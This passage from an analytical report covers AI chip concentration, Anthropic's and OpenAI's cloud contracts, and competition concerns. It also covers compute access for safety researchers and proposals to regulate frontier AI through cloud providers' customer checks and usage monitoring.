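Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the other set of shares. It estimates how much computing the five largest American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving users:

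| Developer | H100 equivalents used | 90% range | Share of the five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

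Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were then in operation, assuming that new chips take three months to install. The five therefore used a little under 40% of the world's working AI chips. Ordinary businesses, advertising and recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and scientific users used the rest.

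The index depends heavily on which chips are in the market and on whose shares go into it:

| Market | Counted by owner | Counted by user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI chips | 1,200 to 1,550 | 300 to 800 |
| Only the computing that the five developers use | 1,700 to 2,600 | about 2,200 |

The ranges come from gaps in the data. In the first row, the owner count uses 25% for Google and 11.5% for Meta, which owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. Epoch's published summary doesn't split the other 34.5% between Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The low end assumes an equal split, and the high end assumes that one of the three nearly matched Google. In the user count, the low end assumes that every user outside the five is tiny. The high end counts all of Meta's other work and much of Google's as part of their labs' use, and assumes that every remaining user has as much compute as SpaceX.

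In the second row, the owner count depends on who supplied OpenAI and Anthropic. The low end splits OpenAI's computing evenly between Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and assigns all of Anthropic's to Amazon. The high end assigns OpenAI's computing to Microsoft and more than half of Anthropic's to Google.

Ownership of the world's AI chips is two to four times as concentrated as their use, since the big clouds rent to thousands of customers. For frontier developers' computing, the two counts overlap, so the data can't show which is more concentrated. The concentration score of 2,200 depends heavily on the decision to count five companies, because five equal developers would score 2,000. Adding the leading Chinese labs would lower it.

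A lease can change how much compute each company uses without changing how much it owns. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and moving them from SpaceX to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures raises the concentration index for the five by 140 points. American regulators would presume that a merger with the same effect was harmful, but a merger is hard to undo, and this lease could end within months.

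Use may also become more concentrated. Epoch estimates in its newsletter that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In its deliberately simple projection, their computing grows a third faster than everyone else's, which would double their joint share in two and a half years and bring it to about 80% in five. If they split that share evenly, they would contribute about 3,200 points to the index for all AI chips, compared with 200 if each had 10%. Epoch doesn't expect the trend to continue that far without an enormous rise in spending on chips.

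### Why hourly prices say little about this market

Developers reserve frontier capacity years before it exists, while rental price indexes track chips that a customer can use this week. Microsoft hasn't finished building Fairwater Wisconsin, for example, so nobody can rent it by the hour.

Anthropic's share-sale filings show how far ahead developers buy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Only $70.7 billion (8%) is due in the year after September 2026, and about half is due by the end of 2030.

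The H100 and B200 rent indexes also leave out many of the chips in these clusters. Amazon's New Carlisle site runs on Trainium chips, and most of Google's capacity is TPUs.

Even the rent in a signed contract may not be the real price, because the cloud company often also invests in the developer. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer agrees to spend $30 billion on its cloud. If outside investors would have paid only $8 billion for the shares, the cloud company has in effect given the developer a $2 billion discount, about 7% of the contract. If the shares were worth $12 billion, the developer is in effect paying $2 billion extra. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a deal contains a discount or a surcharge.

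Hourly prices still matter when a large contract can end early, because they affect what each side could get elsewhere.

### What Anthropic has signed

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. The SpaceX terms come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings.

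| Supplier | Amount | Period | How it can end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | if Microsoft breaches, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |
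| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | either side, with 90 days' notice, from January or March 2027 |

Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and SpaceX have similar totals but commit it to very different amounts. Nearly all of the $110 billion it owes Amazon is firm. It will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered everything, but it could end both SpaceX agreements by about the end of May 2027 if it gave notice as early as possible. It would then have paid SpaceX at most $19 billion from December on.

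The SpaceX fee would come to about $37 billion over a full year. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the other three suppliers average about $34 billion a year combined, though it will probably spend more than that. The SpaceX contract is therefore one of Anthropic's largest, and it is also the easiest to cancel.

Under the terms in SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus, the fee was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, which matches Tunguz's $5.27 per chip-hour, and either side could give notice after three months. By October, the fee had more than doubled and the first notice dates had moved to 2027. The new hourly price can't be calculated from the fee alone, which would pay for about 800,000 chips at $5.27 an hour, or about 390,000 at the roughly $11 that SpaceX reportedly charges its largest customers for Blackwell chips.

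Google also rents computing power from SpaceX. *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports payments of $920 million a month until June 2029, about $30 billion in all (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Google could have cancelled if the chips had arrived more than a month after the end of September. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can also leave with 90 days' notice from 2027. Google Cloud said the deal would help it meet demand. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, so its decision to rent more from a rival is strong evidence that chips were short.

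### What OpenAI has signed

OpenAI's contracts are less well documented, and most of their terms come from announcements and press reports. Under a deal announced in October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. OpenAI had already agreed with Oracle on 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, in a contract that the press valued at about $300 billion over five years. In November 2025 it signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon. It also rents from CoreWeave and Google.

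The Oracle capacity is part of Stargate, OpenAI's building programme with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to Quartz (2026), Stargate had planned about 7 gigawatts of its 10-gigawatt target. Abilene's 824 megawatts are about an eighth of the 7 gigawatts, so most of Stargate's planned capacity is still to be built.

Microsoft probably remains OpenAI's largest supplier. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026. OpenAI's president had testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing in all of 2026. Some of the $10 billion may be for things other than computing, such as a share of OpenAI's sales.

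### The Federal Trade Commission's report

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main American competition regulators, studied these ties before most of the current contracts existed. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff published a report on 17 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

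The staff studied the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares or a claim on revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to exclude rivals. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. In exchange, they got large amounts of computing, sometimes at a discount.

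The staff had three worries about competition: other developers might find it harder to get computing and engineers, the contracts could make it costly for a developer to change clouds, and the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information that their rivals couldn't. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who objected to part of the report, became the FTC's chairman three days later.

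Britain's CMA was also looking at these deals, and in March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation. The partners later renegotiated and loosened the exclusive rights. In July 2026 Microsoft gave up exclusive access to OpenAI's models, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026). *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that all three big American clouds were offering them by October.

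The concern about sensitive information has held up better. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus, which warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things about Anthropic's business that inform their own plans. Companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that either has happened. But it comes from one of the developers the FTC studied, nearly two years later, and all three clouds are investors in Anthropic and customers for its models.

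### The case that clouds control developers

Cloud companies' shares in AI developers give them less influence than the size of the investments suggests. Microsoft put over $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and obtained a claim on roughly 49% of its profits, as Carpinelli and colleagues note. Amazon has since invested $50 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. A 5% stake doesn't normally let its holder direct a company.

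Most of the partners' shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". A trust whose trustees have no financial stake chooses most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else.

Capacity gives the clouds a stronger hold on developers. A developer that loses a cluster in the middle of a training run can't replace it quickly, because few other sites are large enough and other customers have usually reserved them. The minimum payments also make it expensive to leave. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft $34 billion a year, about half its annual revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17.0 billion.

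Late delivery can hurt a developer as much as cancellation. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPUs it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. Anthropic can cancel the blocks that Microsoft hasn't delivered, but canceling doesn't give it any chips.

### The case that developers have the upper hand

The big cloud providers depend on very few AI customers. OpenAI accounted for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter. It accounted for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19% of the $578 billion of future work that Amazon's cloud division has under contract.

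SpaceX is more exposed, since an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. In June, SpaceX had told US securities regulators that its business didn't depend on the Anthropic agreements, arguing that either side could leave and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers given the shortage". By late November, it was cutting its rental prices and looking for a customer for 50,000 H200s.

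Anthropic also depends on SpaceX. Its bill for computing and infrastructure was $9.9 billion in the same quarter, and about half of that went to SpaceX if Bloomberg is right and the two companies' accounts match. Anthropic probably gets less than half of its computing from SpaceX, since it seems to be paying SpaceX more per chip than it pays Amazon or Google.

Anthropic can move work between chips more easily than most customers. Its software, which Forlini reports took the company years to build, assigns jobs to Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. OpenAI buys from at least five suppliers. A developer with several suppliers can give its next contract to whichever offers the best terms, even if it can't leave its existing contracts.

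### How the balance shifts

When few companies can supply a large cluster and few can use one, they bargain over the rent, and the result depends on each side's alternatives. Suppose the owner's next-best tenant would pay $5 an hour and the developer would have to pay $9 elsewhere. Any rent between $5 and $9 leaves both better off than no deal. In a shortage, the next-best tenant might offer $8, so the rent would be at least that much. In a glut, the developer might find chips elsewhere for $6 and wouldn't pay more.

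The history of the SpaceX deal fits this fairly well. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short notice period. B200 rents then kept climbing into the autumn, so SpaceX had more to gain from being able to leave. In the same months, Anthropic agreed to a much larger fee and got a later date for the first possible notice. Part of the increase paid for extra chips, so the terms don't show how much Anthropic paid for the later date.

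Anthropic's option to leave its SpaceX lease became more valuable once rents began to fall. IT之家 relays a report that an Anthropic executive told financial analysts in November that the lease wouldn't last beyond the middle of 2027. Musk has denied this, and each side would gain bargaining power by seeming willing to end the lease. SpaceX may badly need tenants by then because, according to the same report, it plans to add about 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 at a cost of $390 billion.

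The other three contracts are much less sensitive to the market. Anthropic has promised payments until at least 2033, and the clouds have promised capacity they mostly still have to build. If AI demand disappoints, Anthropic will be paying for computing it doesn't need. If chips become scarcer, the clouds will have sold capacity that other customers, or their own AI teams, would have paid more for, and they may be tempted to deliver late.

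Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on its cloud suppliers. Through a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the capacity from them for $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini lists Broadcom, Google and Amazon as Anthropic's largest infrastructure partners in 2026, with potential financing of up to $42 billion, $20 billion and $15 billion respectively. Google and Amazon might therefore finance some of the capacity meant to reduce Anthropic's dependence on cloud suppliers.

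## Whether safety researchers can get the compute they need

Anthropic's computing contracts run to hundreds of billions of dollars, while many outside researchers who study the safety of frontier models have a handful of chips. How much this holds them back depends on what they study. Some safety research fits on one server, and some needs a developer's permission, which researchers can't get by renting chips.

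### How much computing the research uses

Interpretability researchers, who look inside a model to work out how it produces its answers, and people who write tests for harmful behaviour can often use a small open-weight model and a single eight-GPU node. A month on one node takes 5,840 GPU-hours, which would cost about $16,000 at the $2.74 per GPU-hour that neocloud customers were paying for H100s in mid-October 2026.

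Fine-tuning a large open model takes more chips, mostly for their memory. A team might want to test how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards with a day of fine-tuning. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model alone takes 13 chips. If the team needs four nodes, thirty one-day runs use about 23,000 GPU-hours and cost $63,000.

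Training experiments are more expensive because researchers have to train a model from scratch several times, changing one thing each time. For example, they might remove everything about dangerous pathogens from the training text and check what the finished model still knows. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates that eight H100s would take 32 days to train Pythia-6.9B, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters. That is about 6,100 GPU-hours, so twenty versions would cost about $337,000. Pythia-6.9B is very small by current standards, and results from it may not hold for a frontier model.

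Only the developer has the weights of a closed frontier model. Outsiders can pay to send it questions, but they can't look inside it, retrain it or test it before release unless the developer agrees.

### A three-month budget

A safety team that wanted 64 connected H100s for three months would need about 140,000 GPU-hours, enough for the twenty Pythia runs and a few failed ones.

| Price per GPU-hour | What the price is | Cost of the project |
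| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.70 | Typical one-year contract, October 2025 | $238,000 |
| $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals, October 2026 | $384,000 |
| $6.88 | Most expensive tier of list prices, May 2026 | $964,000 |

The team couldn't really get the lowest price, even in 2025, because it required a one-year rental. Renting 64 H100s for a year at $1.70 per hour each cost $953,000, nearly as much as renting them for three months at the highest price.

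The table also assumes that the chips are always in use. Researchers have to read the results of one experiment before they design the next, which can leave chips idle. If the chips were busy 60% of the time, each useful hour would cost $4.57 at the middle price.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one of the larger funds for this kind of work. Its 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1,000,000. At the middle price, the smallest grant would pay for 64 H100s for about two weeks, and the largest would pay for all three months with around 70% left for salaries and other expenses. AISI can also add cloud credits.

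The project would be a big expense for many universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) covers 146 of the most research-intensive American universities. In states that have historically won little federal research money, the median university spent $6.1 million a year on computing research, and this one experiment would take 6% of that. The median elsewhere was $14.9 million.

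The same amount is trivial for a frontier developer. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for December 2025, OpenAI uses 140,000 GPU-hours in about five minutes.

### What academics have had to work with

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, the newest data-centre chip in the survey, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

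Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. Forty-one percent said their cluster couldn't run one job across several nodes, which rules out much of the fine-tuning and training described above. Most used their chips to fine-tune models, run them and train small ones. Only 17% did any pre-training (the long first stage of training a language model), all on models with under a billion parameters.

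The survey was small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and academic chat channels, so people frustrated about compute may have been more likely to answer. It is also more than two years old, but Allen and Taufer still relied on it in November 2026 for the number of GPUs an academic can use, which suggests that nobody has published a better one.

The newer evidence is patchier. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found that university systems had an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users in 2024, and most of them were A100s. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that almost half of the people using advanced computing in a British government-commissioned survey relied on local or private clusters. Academics got just under a third of their computing from national facilities, though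 the survey probably overrepresented people who already used those facilities.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers using more computing tended to get more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers at leading language-processing conferences, found that more computing didn't guarantee more impact, which is compatible with the first result. Both studied published papers, so neither could count the experiments that people gave up on because they had no chips.

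That gap affects how to interpret all of these surveys. A researcher who discussed a survey of academic computing with AIhub found less concern than expected, and thought this was because academics without much computing had already moved into subfields that don't need it. For example, someone who switched from training experiments to interpretability in 2022 might now truthfully say they have enough chips.

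### Public and donated computing

Governments offer computing to researchers free of charge, though mostly in amounts below the 140,000 GPU-hours of the example.

| Programme | Size of an award | Wait | Who can apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR start-up request (US) | capped, for up to 3 months | up to 2 weeks | People at eligible US organisations |
| NAIRR full request (US) | depends on the proposal, for up to 12 months | up to 3 months, then 1 to 3 weeks of setup | People at eligible US organisations |
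| AIRR Gateway (UK) | up to 10,000 GPU-hours, for 3 months | about a month | People at UK universities, companies and other organisations |
| AIRR open access call (UK, 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, for 6 or 12 months | at least 5 weeks after the deadline | People at UK universities, companies and other organisations |

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has led a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists 752 H100s and 608 similar Grace Hopper chips on the pilot's federally funded machines, alongside many older GPUs. The example project would use about 5% of those 1,360 chips for three months, and most of the machines also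 serve other researchers.

Companies donate the rest. NSF announced that the neocloud Voltage Park would give one million H100 hours, enough for about seven projects like the example. Nvidia gives each project at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). With eight GPUs per server, that minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours, a sixth of what the example needs.

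NAIRR is a fairly good fit for safety researchers, since its focus areas include AI interpretability, security and trust, but winning a large share of its computing time may be harder. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive universities accounted for about three-quarters of the computing time on America's national research computing systems as a whole from 2014 to 2023.

More money is coming, though not all of it will buy chips. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes the center's job as running a national portal, coordinating the organisations that supply computing, and helping users. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports a separate plan for ten regional hubs. If each hub got $10 million and spent it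 all on H100 servers at $336,300 each, including networking, it would have about 240 chips.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has more large awards to give. Its biggest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Grace Hopper chips. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route for newcomers and small tests. Gateway provides 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to run four or five chips continuously, which is about what the typical academic in the 2024 survey already had. Staff sort applications into three tiers and choose among the good ones partly at random, giving priority to people who haven't used AIRR before.

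*AI open access call* (2026) set aside up to 8 million GPU-hours, enough for 57 projects the size of the 64-chip one. Its priorities were scientific, such as fusion, medicine and materials, and did not include safety. A safety team could have applied under "AI for scientific discovery", which included new algorithms and software tools, but would have competed with people building tools for scientists. The Gateway is more open to safety work, since it lists research on robustness to attacks and on responsible AI.

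Demand is catching up with AIRR's capacity. Salmon reports that an official evaluation counted 414 projects at 43 universities and found capacity sufficient in the early phase. The evaluation also found signs of strain as the government began giving compute to start-ups through its Sovereign AI fund. The government can also pause a project's access to make room for urgent national work.

California and the European Union offer less to safety researchers for now. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets up a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. The plan is due by 1 January 2027 and the work depends on future funding, so CalCompute probably has no chips to offer yet. The EU is building AI Factories around its public supercomputers. According to AI Compute Access, an anonymous website, the EU has committed about €55 million, matched by national governments, to a network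 of "antennas" that gives other countries lighter access to the factories.

Nearly all of these programmes require an employer in an eligible country. NAIRR doesn't accept Gmail addresses, and the Gateway requires a project lead whose contract outlasts the project. AISI, unusually, accepts independent teams from anywhere. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme offers grants, office space and computing, but gives priority to people who will work from its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

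### Is price the main barrier?

*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* (2025) calls public cloud computing "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research and recommends adding computing allocations to grants. Khandelwal and colleagues argued for buying machines instead of renting them. In 2024 an eight-A100 machine cost under $200,000, while reserving one at Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

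That comparison makes buying look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out running costs and interest. In Feng and Stiller's estimate for a newer server, these bring the five-year total to about 1.8 times the purchase price. At that ratio, the A100 machine would cost roughly $350,000 over five years, still far less than Amazon's price. Buying works well for a department that can keep eight chips busy for years, but it is a poor way to get 64 chips for three months.

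Prices can also rise while a team waits for a grant decision. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, reported that the rent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips had risen 48% in 60 days, to $4.08 an hour. Over those 60 days, the cost of renting 64 of them for three months would have risen from about $386,000 to $572,000.

### Or finding chips at all?

In the spring of 2026, on-demand H100s were sold out, and researchers who had the money to rent GPUs could not always get them. Fortune (2026) reported in April that GPUs were scarce even for researchers inside Nvidia. Three-month projects have the most trouble in such a market, because GPU owners who can choose their customers prefer those who will commit for five years.

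If the problem is scarcity, cash grants won't solve it, but a funder could sign a long lease itself and divide the hours among its grantees. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour would have cost $20.6 million. If grantees had kept the chips busy 80% of the time, that would have covered 50 projects of the example's size, at about $412,000 each.

That is slightly more than the $384,000 each team would have paid on its own in October, so the lease would give the funder certainty but no savings. The funder would also have been locked into the lease when rents began to fall in November. A safety team with cash might have got a good deal on the surplus servers that start-ups were trying to pass on by early December. Public clusters that reserve some of their chips for short projects give safety teams compute at lower cost, because the government has already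 paid for the machines.

### Or people who can use them?

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers some years ago and found that computing wasn't their main constraint. More of them named talent than computing as an important factor in a project's success. The survey covered AI research in general, at a time when much less of it depended on very large models, so it is weak evidence of what a safety team would need to fine-tune one today.

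The experiments by Khandelwal and colleagues are better evidence for hiring engineers. With ordinary settings, four A100s would have taken 41 days to train Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. With the best combination of known speed-ups the researchers found, the same chips would take 18 days. A saving of that size on the 64-chip project would be worth about $215,000, more than a year's pay for an engineer on $200,000. An experienced team would gain less because it would already use some of these tricks.

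*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* suggests that universities hire research software engineers, who work alongside scientists and keep their code usable after students leave. Allen and Taufer add that applying for computing takes time. Faculty at universities with few support staff write the proposals and manage the awards themselves, on top of heavy teaching. NSF's funding rate fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year, so more of those proposals are now rejected.

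### Or getting at the models?

People who test frontier models depend on the developer's chips, so the developer decides how much access they get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers, and each has a usage cap that runs out before they can finish a large test. Testers also told Axios that good tests of hacking ability were becoming too expensive to build, so money still matters, but even a large grant wouldn't give them more time with a model.

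Free access to released models can also stall. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared ten programmes that give academics AI tools, credits or computing, including NAIRR and several run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly all specified who could apply, but six didn't state how long access would last, and seven didn't report whether anyone used it.

Lavinda also had her own award, a workspace for 25 people. Her university required a review even for free AI tools, so she requested one. Eighteen days later, she had received only an automated ticket. A delay that long could take up a fifth of a three-month project. This is only one case, though, and the two rounds of AI-assisted coding behind the comparison disagreed on several details.

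Price and scarcity mostly stop training experiments and larger fine-tuning jobs. For a small interpretability project, $16,000 of computing is a minor cost next to a salary, and the project is more likely to lack people who know how to do the work. Testers of unreleased models mostly need more time and better access. A government that wanted one cheap improvement might do best to reserve part of an existing public cluster for safety teams that need 50 to 100 connected chips for a few months, since neither small awards nor ordinary grants meet that need well.

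### Credits from the companies under study

Laboratories also give researchers credits. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered grants of up to $50,000 each for safety research on open-weight models, to spend on Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning them. The full $50,000 would pay for about 13% of the example project if it could be spent on H100s at $2.74 an hour, and it is enough for many smaller fine-tuning studies.

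Credits cost the giver less than their face value. At a list price of $6.88 an hour, $50,000 in credits buys about 7,300 H100 hours. Those hours cost the owner about $14,000 if the chips cost $1.91 an hour to own and run, and only about $1,500 in electricity if they would otherwise have sat idle. This gives companies a good reason to donate credits when demand is slack, and researchers a reason to expect fewer donations in a shortage. Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service were listed as "on pause" among NAIRR's donors in September 2025, but chips were easy to rent then, so something other than a shortage must have caused the pauses. Credits can also tie researchers to one company's tools, as they do with start-ups.

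The bigger worry for safety research is that the laboratory providing the compute may also be the subject of the study. A researcher who relies on its credits might avoid a project that would embarrass it, or soften the write-up. Nobody knows how often this happens, because a researcher who drops an idea leaves no record. When a programme doesn't state how long access lasts, a researcher who loses it after a critical paper can't tell whether the laboratory was punishing them or the award had just ended.

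The danger is much smaller for work on open models. If a team uses Tinker credits to show that someone can remove an open model's safeguards, anyone with a few nodes can download the model and check the result. Thinking Machines also invites work on measuring the risks of such models, which could produce results it doesn't like. With a closed model, only the developer can let others repeat the test, so a tester who loses access can't easily defend a disputed finding.

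Donors to NAIRR can learn about research before it starts, because the committee that matches projects to machines includes someone from every organisation that supplies the machines, according to Michael and Middelkoop. Applicants who want only government-funded computing can ask to be hidden from the private partners. A safety researcher planning to criticise one of those partners should probably take that option, but would lose the donated chips and the free use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that NAIRR offers.

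Pooling money from several donors partly addresses this problem. OpenAI has put £5.6 million into AISI's alignment fund, but a public body runs the fund and other donors contribute, so a grantee who criticises OpenAI risks less than one who relies on credits from OpenAI itself. The fund could still come to depend on its largest donors. Laboratories that run their own programmes could remove much of the worry, at almost no cost, by setting a fixed end date, promising not to withdraw access over findings, and giving up any right to approve papers before publication. These terms protect access to unreleased models less well, because the developer has to choose testers again for each new model.

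## Whether governments can regulate AI through cloud providers

Cloud providers can withhold computing from customers that break the law. Governments already use banks in this way, requiring them to identify their customers, keep records, and report and sometimes block suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for companies that supply large amounts of computing to AI developers.

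### What the proposal asks of providers

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers protect customers' models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, check some of what customers tell the government, and help enforce the rules by refusing service.

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before they train a model above a certain size, and a developer asks a cloud company for 60,000 chips for three months. The cloud company finds out who owns the developer and provides the chips only after getting proof that the developer has notified the government. While the chips are running, the company compares their use with what the developer declared. If a job declared as several small models looks like one large model, the company asks for an explanation. If the explanation is poor, it can tell the regulator, slow the job down or stop it.

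The proposal would affect few customers because it covers only frontier AI. A safety team renting 64 chips for three months, for example, would have nothing to declare. Heim and colleagues also want providers to keep most records private and contact the government only when the law requires it or when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The main exception is very large training runs, which providers might have to report every time.

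### What a provider can see

The proposal depends on what a provider can learn without reading its customers' code. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of others. Their findings come to roughly this:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, payment details, location | Yes | Some of it |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
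| Power use, and traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the cluster healthy | Partly, at the cost of slower work |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at the cost of slower work |
| Code, training data and model settings | No, by design | Providers normally can't look |

The billing record is the most useful of these because it limits how large a training run could have been. The number of operations in a run is

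$$C = N \times T \times s \times u$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *T* the time they run, *s* each chip's peak speed and *u* the share of that speed the job achieves. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That is about 130 million GPU-hours, or $355 million at the neocloud transaction price of mid-October 2026. No provider could overlook a customer of that size.

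Providers can rule out most other customers with the same calculation, without knowing what they ran. For example, a customer who rented 1,000 H100s for a whole year had only about 7% of the chip time that such a run needs.

A customer with 60,000 chips might be using them to answer users' questions, not to train a model. Telling these uses apart takes more detailed data. When Heim and colleagues wrote, a large training run kept its chips steadily busy, sent traffic between servers in regular patterns and exchanged little data with the internet. In one study they cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy.

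Software with a 5% error rate can produce mostly false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 jobs a year, of which 20 are very large training runs. The software would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag 99 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. If the provider first used billing records to narrow the list to 40 jobs on very large clusters, including all 20 training runs, the software would raise about 20 alarms and only one would be false.

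Training has probably become harder to recognise since then. Developers now do much more reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a lot of text and learns from how graders score it. Writing that text uses chips much as answering users does. Heim and colleagues expected such changes and said that providers would have to keep updating their methods.

A cloud provider can't tell how dangerous a model is. It can't see whether a developer trained on hazardous biological data or actually ran the safety tests it reported to the government. Confidential computing might eventually help. The H100 and some other chips can run code in a sealed area and certify what ran there, so a developer could prove a test result without revealing the model. As of 2024, nobody had shown that this worked for large training runs.

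### Two American rules that never took hold

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out parts of the 2023 executive order. It would have required American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. The government could also have ordered them to restrict access for foreign accounts, or whole countries, with a record of cyberattacks through American clouds.

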